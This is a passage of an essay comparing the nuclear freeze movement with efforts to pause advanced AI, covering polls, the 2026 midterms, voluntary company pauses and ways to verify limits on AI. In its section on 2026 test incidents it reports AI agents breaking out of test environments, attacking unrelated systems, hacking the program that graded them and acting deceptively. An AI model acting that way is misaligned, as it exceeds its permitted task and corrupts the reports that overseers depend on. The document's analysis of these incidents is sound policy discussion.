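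Unlike the freeze, Sanders and Casar's bill would stop American developers first and seek agreements with other countries afterwards, which could weaken the belief that *the policy reduces the danger*. Forsberg thought her proposal had to bind both superpowers to attract ordinary Americans. A voter who fears Chinese AI may think the bill would leave the danger in place and put China ahead. Supporters can answer that a ban on the leading American companies would at least delay the danger, and that the United States could hardly ask China to stop while American companies carried on.

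Whether such campaigns can move governments depends partly on their allies. *Efficacy of AI activism*, an online discussion that used the freeze as a precedent, estimated that protest had raised the chance of Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. These are personal judgments, and Reagan never accepted a freeze. The discussion was pessimistic about an AI pause because few elites supported one. That has since begun to change. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Casar-Sanders bill. These employees may help persuade people who can't judge the technical claims, as retired admirals did for the freeze.

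### An AI version of The Day After

Some campaigners want a film that would do for AI what they believe *The Day After* did for nuclear war. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on an AI forum, repeats the claim that the film depressed Reagan and helped turn him toward arms control. Reagan's diary is better evidence that the film depressed him than that it changed his policy, since he also took it as an argument for keeping a deterrent.

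According to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'*, the technology ethicist Tristan Harris compared *The Day After* with *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary in which he appears. His comparison expresses a hope for the documentary, not a measurement of its effect. Audience figures would not show its effect either, because *The Day After* reached 100 million people without measurably changing their views on policy. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they saw the documentary, asking both how frightened they were and whether they thought anyone could do anything about AI.

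An AI film may also achieve less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that viewers in 1983 could draw on real memories. They had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many older people around the world had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a film about one may seem like just more science fiction.

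### What experiments on AI warnings have found

Warnings can raise people's estimates of the risk, at least immediately afterward. Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, tested this there on March 11, 2026. Soares gave a talk based on his book, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

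That change is smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants gave the same answer both times. The 15 who had known a little about the subject changed the most. Nine of them gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten who called themselves experts gave a higher estimate, and two gave a lower one.

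The study had no comparison group, and participants may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who also helped write the study. They were also not typical of the public, since 93 percent already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction when they arrived. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether participants felt able to influence the outcome or planned to act.

In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent more supportive of federal regulation. Participants reported their own changes in opinion, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

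*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who saw apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to the harm AI is already doing, although critics often object that talk of extinction distracts from it. In a summary quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes said that the study sampled 10,800 people and that they consistently put bias, misinformation and lost jobs ahead of catastrophe. Any substantial distraction should have shown up in a sample that large. The study can't show whether legislators or journalists, who have limited time, neglect one danger when they take up the other.

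People can worry about several dangers and still be readier to act on some than on others. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by showing 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages from which the person picked the most and least compelling. Every message therefore appeared about

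*15 × 4 × 1,063 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,500 times*

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is probably reliable for these 18 messages, but it doesn't measure how effectively each one would get people to act. Suppose a message about jobs would get 40 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 35. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would lose every comparison between the two, yet it would get nearly as many signatures.

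Recruiting people through fear for their jobs also has a problem. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining, like a shelter in 1982, gives a worried person something to do alone, but it does nothing to prevent AI catastrophe. Workers who turn to politics may still ask for limits on layoffs rather than on superintelligence. The atomic scientists had a similar problem when the fear they aroused increased support for more bombs.

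The research firm Engagious tried to lead people from present problems to future ones. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

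The second script replaced the executives with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says that people no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering. But the second script also differed in other ways. For instance, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it argued that AI is dehumanizing rather than that it makes people dumber. The incident probably helped, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

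Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaign may therefore not need to frighten people to win their approval for such rules. But the freeze campaign found that people who approve of a policy may do nothing more to support it.

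| Study | Participants | What varied | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Time: before or after a talk on the threat | Perceived risk, confidence and priority |
| Wilson | Pilot sample | Nothing; everyone learned about the threat | Self-reported change in concern and support for regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Which account of AI people met | Concern about present and future harms |
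| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Which danger the message described, and how | Which messages people chose as most and least compelling |
| Engagious | Focus groups in two rounds | Mainly the evidence for the threat | Reactions to messages and policies |

None of these studies varied efficacy separately from threat, and none recorded whether people later wrote to a legislator or took any other action. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to varying efficacy, since some of their messages appealed to consensus or to what other people do. Those messages did worse than ones that described a concrete risk, but they didn't test the effect of telling people that governments listen.

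A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive a frightening message, evidence that citizens have changed technology policy, both, or neither. Researchers would then count how many people in each group sent a letter to Congress. If 8 percent wrote after receiving both and 4 percent did in each of the other groups, researchers would need about 3,700 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the messages worked better together. That is about a third as many people as Hoes and Gilardi studied.

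### Whether people think they have influence

Surveys suggest that many Americans want AI to be developed more cautiously than they expect it to be. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73 percent favored slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until developers could show that advanced AI was safe. Yet about half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. The institute organized the March 2023 letter, so it has a stake in the subject, but other pollsters have found similar unease. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, while 2 percent said too slowly.

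The gap between what people want and what they expect may be due to low external political efficacy. But people could also expect Congress to pass a law and companies to evade it. One woman in the Engagious groups asked who was "regulating the regulators". Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* found that most Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. But people who can't avoid a chatbot at work may still believe they can vote for someone who will regulate it.

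### The 2026 midterms as a test

The elections of November 3, 2026, showed that voters can stop some AI projects directly. Forty-one local ballot contests concerned data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The side opposing development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. A law professor quoted by Mills saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

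The people who voted on data centers had more power than those who voted on the freeze in 1982. Conway, New Hampshire, could only ask Washington to stop building missiles, but a town that refuses a data center keeps it from being built there. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity.

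But blocking a data center is a weak way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) recounts the technology journalist Casey Newton's point that companies can move data centers to other states or countries, or even into space. Many voters also had other reasons to object, such as electricity bills and water use, so they may have got what they wanted without making superintelligence any less likely.

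AI's effect on the choice between candidates is harder to determine. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told Mills's publication that AI was the bottom option in his survey, with 1 percent of voters saying it drove their vote. An NBC exit poll cited in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) found that 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. As with the Toronto teenagers and nuclear war, the wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. A voter who cared most about prices could also have called AI a major factor.

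Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records in favor of rapid AI development. Without a comparison with Republicans who won, this is weak evidence that voters punished candidates for supporting AI. If 80 percent of all House Republicans had such records, we would expect 12 of any 15 losers to have them too.

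By Gage's count, political committees that favored safety or opposed the AI industry spent $44.4 million, while pro-industry committees spent $27.9 million. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the anti-industry committees lost. Some of them would probably have lost anyway, in an election where Democrats won more seats than almost anyone had predicted. But the results show that industry money could not guarantee victory. Shakeel Hashim, who edits a publication on AI policy, thinks members of Congress will now fear that money less.

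Hashim concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes but that the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong legislation. He expects a bill with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models in the first months of 2027. That would resemble the pause in the Sanders bill more than its ban, and it would still need President Trump's signature. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. To override a veto, they would need two thirds of each chamber:

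*Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republican votes*

*House: 290 − 261 = 29 Republican votes*

They would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, so Trump is the larger obstacle. Hashim thinks he might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. But Trump had resisted calls for more oversight as recently as September, and his party's defeat doesn't oblige him to change his mind.

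A woman in Ohio who feared AI in 2026 could vote for Sherrod Brown, who beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers." She could reasonably conclude that voters can change who sits in Congress, but she would have less reason to think the new members will pass a law that covers the most dangerous AI. Newton compares the coming debate over AI with the one over social media after 2016, which never led to meaningful regulation by Congress.

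### Whether doom messages cause distrust or fatalism

Campaigners need to consider who delivers the warning. When a chief executive says that his own product might kill everyone, listeners may suspect a sales pitch or wonder why he keeps building it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42 percent of people in five countries thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. The Engagious results suggest that campaigners should cite real incidents instead, especially when addressing conservatives. Employees who call for limits on their own industry may also seem more sincere, but this still needs to be tested.

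A related objection is that people fear AI only because of films. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the view that culture has conditioned people to be afraid. It may have, and participants in the second Engagious round did mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But these films don't show whether the danger is real, and the people who mentioned them generally found the warning more plausible than people in the first round had.

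Fatalism is the more serious problem for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues think that a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book will make most people defend themselves against the thought of death and dismiss the warning. They base this on research about reminders of death in other settings. But the pooled experiments don't show that fear appeals reliably backfire, and viewers of *The Day After* felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but more inclined to try to prevent one. The warning could still discourage some listeners, and the AI studies don't show how many.

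The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also begins with "if." They claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it, so a ban that worked would remove the danger. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent if companies carry on unimpeded. One thinks an international ban would cut it to 5 percent, and the other thinks a ban would fail and leave it at 70. The first has a very strong reason to campaign for a ban and the second has none, though a survey about the danger would record them as equally pessimistic.

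Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the audience's median risk estimate of 70 percent is not evidence of fatalism. To detect fatalism, Kestin and Soares would also have had to ask how high the risk would be if governments imposed a ban.

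## Where the comparison with AI fails

Freeze supporters knew what nuclear weapons did, could name the two governments that had to stop building them, and could rely on satellites to spot much of any cheating. People who want to slow AI are in a weaker position on all three points. But they have an advantage, because private companies build AI and need staff, customers and investors, any of whom might refuse to help.

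### A danger that nobody has seen

In 1982 Americans disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was, but few disputed what a warhead would do to a city. They knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and doctors could base their warnings on known injuries and the number of hospital beds. No AI catastrophe has happened, so experts disagree about what one would look like as well as how likely it is.

People who warn about AI give very different estimates of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also warns that people could lose control of AI, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei does more to assert that AI will turn out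 well than to argue for it.

As an invented example, suppose two experts agree that there is an 80 percent chance of someone building superintelligence within 20 years. One thinks it would then cause a catastrophe with a probability of 90 percent, and the other thinks 1 percent. Their estimates of the overall risk are

*0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent*

*0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8 percent*

In Witte's terms, a listener who believes the second expert may never get past judging the threat to asking what to do about it.

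Forecasts about superintelligence concern a system that nobody has built, whereas the scientists who forecast nuclear winter were extrapolating from a weapon whose effects they had measured. AI campaigners can reply that nobody in 1982 had seen a war with thousands of warheads either, and that scientists soon revised the models behind the nuclear winter forecasts. Even so, AI campaigners have more work to do before an audience accepts that the threat is real.

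### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave people who warn about AI risk something more concrete to cite. In the best known, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of these agents attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work.

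eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had reached real organizations during tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises were one cause of recent incidents.

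These events are good evidence that AI agents can do harmful things their developers did not intend, and that developers can fail to contain them. They are weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss, because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People can doubt this forecast and still accept everything he says about the incident.

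The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a closer nuclear parallel to the Hugging Face incident than Hiroshima is. In those years, American warning systems wrongly indicated Soviet missile attacks. Some people concluded that the system was dangerous, while others concluded that it worked, because officers recognized the mistakes in time. People can disagree about the Hugging Face incident in the same way.

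The public can understand such an incident once someone explains it, as participants in Engagious's focus groups did, though few had heard of it before. By 1982, Americans had been seeing pictures of Hiroshima for decades, but campaigners who rely on the AI incidents have to tell people what happened before they can ask for anything, and explain why an event that hurt nobody matters.

### What people would give up

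A nuclear freeze would have taken nothing from most households except whatever protection they thought new missiles gave them. But more than a billion people use AI, and many of them benefit from it at work or at home. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

In Rogers's theory, losing these benefits counts as a cost of the response. How much it should count depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that a one-year pause would delay medical advances and cost 5 million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The pause would save lives on average if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than

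*5 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 1,600*

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears will think this test is easy to pass. Someone who puts the risk near zero sees only the delay, and a patient waiting for a treatment may object even if a pause would do more good than harm overall. Supporters of nuclear missiles had a similar objection to the freeze, which they thought would lead to deaths by weakening deterrence. But nobody could see a missile preventing a war the way a chatbot user can see what AI does for her every day.

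People give up less if campaigners ask only for a halt to more powerful systems, because existing ones would remain available. A campaign that seems to threaten existing tools will meet more resistance, and it would add little safety if the main danger comes from future systems.

### Workers, customers, investors and courts

The Pentagon was the only buyer of MX missiles, so opponents could not hurt sales with a boycott. AI companies sell to the public and compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Customers and researchers can therefore try to reduce the danger without going through government, by refusing to buy from these companies or work for them. This strengthens some people's belief that they can act.

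Workers have the most direct influence. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Amodei benefits from presenting Anthropic as a good example, but the mechanism is plausible because a company that loses researchers to a rival has a reason to find out why.

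Public warnings by researchers may also have had some effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals. His statement followed resignations across the field and a widely read warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also followed the security incidents, so it cannot be attributed to the warnings alone.

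Customers have less power than this might suggest. That same month OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing capacity. If a few thousand worried subscribers had canceled, OpenAI could have given their places to people who wanted to join. A large business customer that demanded safety tests before renewing a contract would have more influence.

Investors may oppose a pause in AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors that it could eventually compete for more than $30 trillion in revenue. Shareholders who bought in hope of that revenue would lose from a long pause. Others might fear the cost of an accident and press for caution.

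If an AI agent damages a business's systems, the business can sue the developer, and the prospect of large damages gives companies a reason to be careful. But courts mostly compensate people after a harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. The law can also hinder a pause. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

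The woman in Ohio is unlikely to be an AI researcher, a large customer or a major shareholder. She can easily cancel a subscription, but showing that it mattered would be as hard as showing that a letter to Congress did. The extra levers therefore help a small group of insiders more than they help the public that a mass campaign tries to recruit. Insiders can still help the public indirectly, because a researcher who resigns in protest is evidence that some people who know AI well share the fear.

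### Companies that paused by themselves

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as writing code, and a program rewards good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and extend its monitoring. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

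OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It estimated in August that monitoring, one of the new precautions, added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

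These pauses show that OpenAI can stop when it wants to, but not that other AI developers would stop too. In 1982, people had the same doubt about the Soviet Union, though nobody doubted that the United States could stop building missiles. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Altman told his staff that competitors might refuse to slow down.

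Nuclear powers have also paused alone. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. A government or company that pauses alone can show good faith, but it alone takes on the disadvantages of pausing, and it has more reason to resume the longer nobody follows.

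Anthropic did change its position within weeks. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the user Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic had delayed a large training run until January 2027. This is more than either superpower did in response to a rival's pause in the 1980s.

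"Pacing" is still much less than a freeze. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to make their systems safe. Reagan's aides once considered adopting the language of the freeze while keeping their own policy, and campaigners have reason to check whether "pacing" is more than a similar change of language. Karpf objects that the companies would be policing themselves. A company's leaders would decide when to resume as well as when to pause, and they have a financial interest in resuming early.

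OpenAI has asked for rules that would restrict AI developers, including itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety measures in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A campaign could hold the company to this by asking Congress to make it law. Freeze supporters could not do the same with the Reagan administration, which never said it wanted Congress to restrict its missiles.

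### What inspectors would measure

Satellites could photograph missile silos, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what the photographs showed. Satellites can also find large data centers, but photographs don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful model. An agreement to limit AI therefore has to specify something else that inspectors can check.

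The simplest candidate is training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Some rules apply only to models above 10²⁶ calculations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Suppose that each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. To reach that total in 100 days, a developer would need

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips*

Inspectors could hope to find a site of that size. They could check purchases of chips and electricity, then examine records of what the chips had done. But a computing threshold works only if dangerous models need at least that much computing, and Anthropic has given reasons to doubt that they do.

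Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years to better training methods. If a new method gives the same result with a third of the computing, the developer in the example needs only about 9,600 chips. A second improvement of that size would reduce the number to 3,200.

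Nuclear inspectors had less trouble with changing technical requirements. Engineers improved warheads, but they did not cut the plutonium needed for each one by two-thirds every year or two. An inspector who knew what a weapons program needed in 1982 could expect its needs to be much the same in 1987.

Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, says that a rule set at 10²⁶ FLOPs would not cover some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his claim that the Hugging Face incident was not regulated because rules relied on this threshold. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. In the example above, a developer could reach 10²⁵ with about 2,900 chips, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

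### Whether better algorithms defeat inspection

On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such agreement, Plan A, would let everyone see new algorithms and rely on inspectors to watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If a small cluster is enough for dangerous use, a secret project becomes easier. Another user concluded that a pause under such a plan could not last as long as its designers hoped.

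Nesov thought the damage depended on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so its strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ calculations. He guessed that the latest algorithms roughly triple what developers get from each unit of computing. That reduces the amount of computing an inspector has to look for, but not to a negligible level.

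Some new methods also work best at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small secret project that stole this technique would gain much less from it than a large company. Davidson was writing about how fast AI could improve itself, and he thinks scale dependence has only a small effect on that. Scale dependence may matter more for inspection, but only if the most useful algorithms depend on scale.

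Frontier companies also use far more computing power than one training run requires. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, which a secret project would not do. But developers also need computing power for experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

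*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) therefore proposes limiting how companies use all their computing instead of single training runs. Companies would regularly disclose what share of their computing goes to each purpose, and independent auditors would check the figures. A cap would then limit the computing used for research on making AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, the share for that research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Users would get more from existing AI during the slowdown, which would help answer the objection that a pause takes useful tools away.

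A cap like this also addresses part of Kaplan's point about algorithms, since researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

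### Limits on what a model can do

An agreement could avoid the problem of algorithms by limiting the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts:

*loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that came next)*

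A model that gives high probabilities to the right words has a low loss. The developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat such a limit by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text with a Z in it, and since −log(0) is infinite, its loss would be infinite. By that measure, it would look like the worst possible model. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change in training is cheating.

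Loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for three Claude models, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index despite having nearly the same loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

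He would rather combine several measurements, including what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger, but they are harder to check than a count of missiles. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." A limit that depends on tests also gives a company a reason to want its models to score poorly.

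Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favor limits on loss as a first standard that regulators could improve. Their view resembles the argument for partial arms treaties, which left some weapons out but gave both sides practice in making and checking agreements.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Reagan's officials said nobody could verify a nuclear freeze. Five years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, with inspections neither had accepted before. People who say nobody can verify limits on AI may be making the same mistake, because what inspectors can check depends partly on how much access governments and companies will give them.

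The INF Treaty is a limited precedent, though. It required both sides to get rid of whole classes of missile, which inspectors could count, but not to prove that they had stopped assembling warheads, which Reagan's officials had thought was the hardest part of a freeze to check. Negotiators succeeded partly by choosing something easier to verify. The equivalent for AI would be to start with chips and data centers rather than capabilities.

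Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. He says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

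METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as the American public had to trust intelligence officials who said they could detect Soviet cheating.

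An American nonprofit's word may be enough for American voters, but probably not for China. The Soviets did not have to rely on one, because the INF Treaty let their inspectors visit American bases. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic could learn how to train better models, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors at its own labs. Arms inspections also risked exposing secrets, but a missile's design could not help the other side nearly as quickly as a description of a new algorithm could.

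### Small violations and broken agreements

The freeze supporters' argument that a few secret warheads would make little difference is much weaker for AI. If MIRI is right that one superintelligence could end human control, a single secret project could defeat an agreement that everyone else obeyed. Inspectors would then need to catch nearly every violation. If AI becomes dangerous more gradually, a project with old chips and few researchers would matter less, and the agreement could still work if inspectors missed some violations.

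A pause in AI training that does not restrict research could also become more dangerous over time, whereas a nuclear freeze, by Forsberg's reasoning about missile tests, would have become safer the longer it lasted. During a training pause, researchers can keep inventing better algorithms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn that these unused discoveries could leak, or let a company that broke the agreement catch up very quickly. They still think the delay is probably worthwhile.

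There may also be less time to negotiate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the models improve as much in one year as they used to in

*0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7 years*

Measures of what the models can do have not sped up to the same degree, so this does not mean that AI is becoming dangerous seven times as fast. But the freeze proposal took about two years to get from Forsberg's pamphlet to the House floor, and treaties usually take longer. An AI campaign on that schedule could win limits on systems that developers had already replaced.

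### More than two competitors

The freeze involved two governments, while several American companies and a number of Chinese ones compete in AI. An agreement becomes harder to keep as the number of parties grows. If each party has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

*two parties: 0.9² = 81 percent*

*five parties: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent*

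The parties also watch one another. A company that expects a rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first, so the real chance that every party complies could be lower.

Governments can reduce the number of parties to an AI agreement. A law that binds every American developer would leave the United States and China as the main negotiators, each responsible for its own companies. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons in 1982, but the freeze could leave them out because the two superpowers held nearly all the warheads. An AI agreement could leave out smaller countries for the same reason, but only until better algorithms let them train dangerous models with fewer chips.

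Inequality between the rivals is a harder problem. The superpowers' arsenals were roughly equal in the 1980s, but the United States is ahead of China in AI. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping that lead and the export controls that deny China advanced chips. China could see this as similar to the partial freeze that the Soviet Union rejected in 1964, when it was behind.

China could still accept some limits if it feared losing control of AI. An uncontrolled AI would threaten both China and the United States, whereas an American missile threatened only the Soviet side. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles.

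### Which features carry over

The comparison with AI is weakest on the agreement citizens would be asking for and strongest on how they act.

| Feature of the freeze campaign | Does it apply to AI? | Effect on an AI campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could understand and repeat the demand | Yes | Supports *I can act* |
| Each side could halt by itself for a time | Yes | Shows that a halt is possible, but not that rivals will follow |
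| Frightened people had to work through politics | In part; insiders can also influence companies | Adds another route, mainly for workers and large customers |
| Two governments could cover most of the danger | In part; they would first have to bind their companies | Makes an agreement harder to reach and keep |
| Inspectors could count what the agreement limited | In part; they can count chips more easily than capabilities | Weakens *the policy reduces the danger* |
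| People had seen what the weapons did | No; the 2026 incidents hurt nobody | Makes the threat harder to believe |
| Supporters gave up nothing they used | No | Raises the cost of supporting a halt |
| The two sides were roughly equal | No | Gives the side that is behind a reason to refuse |
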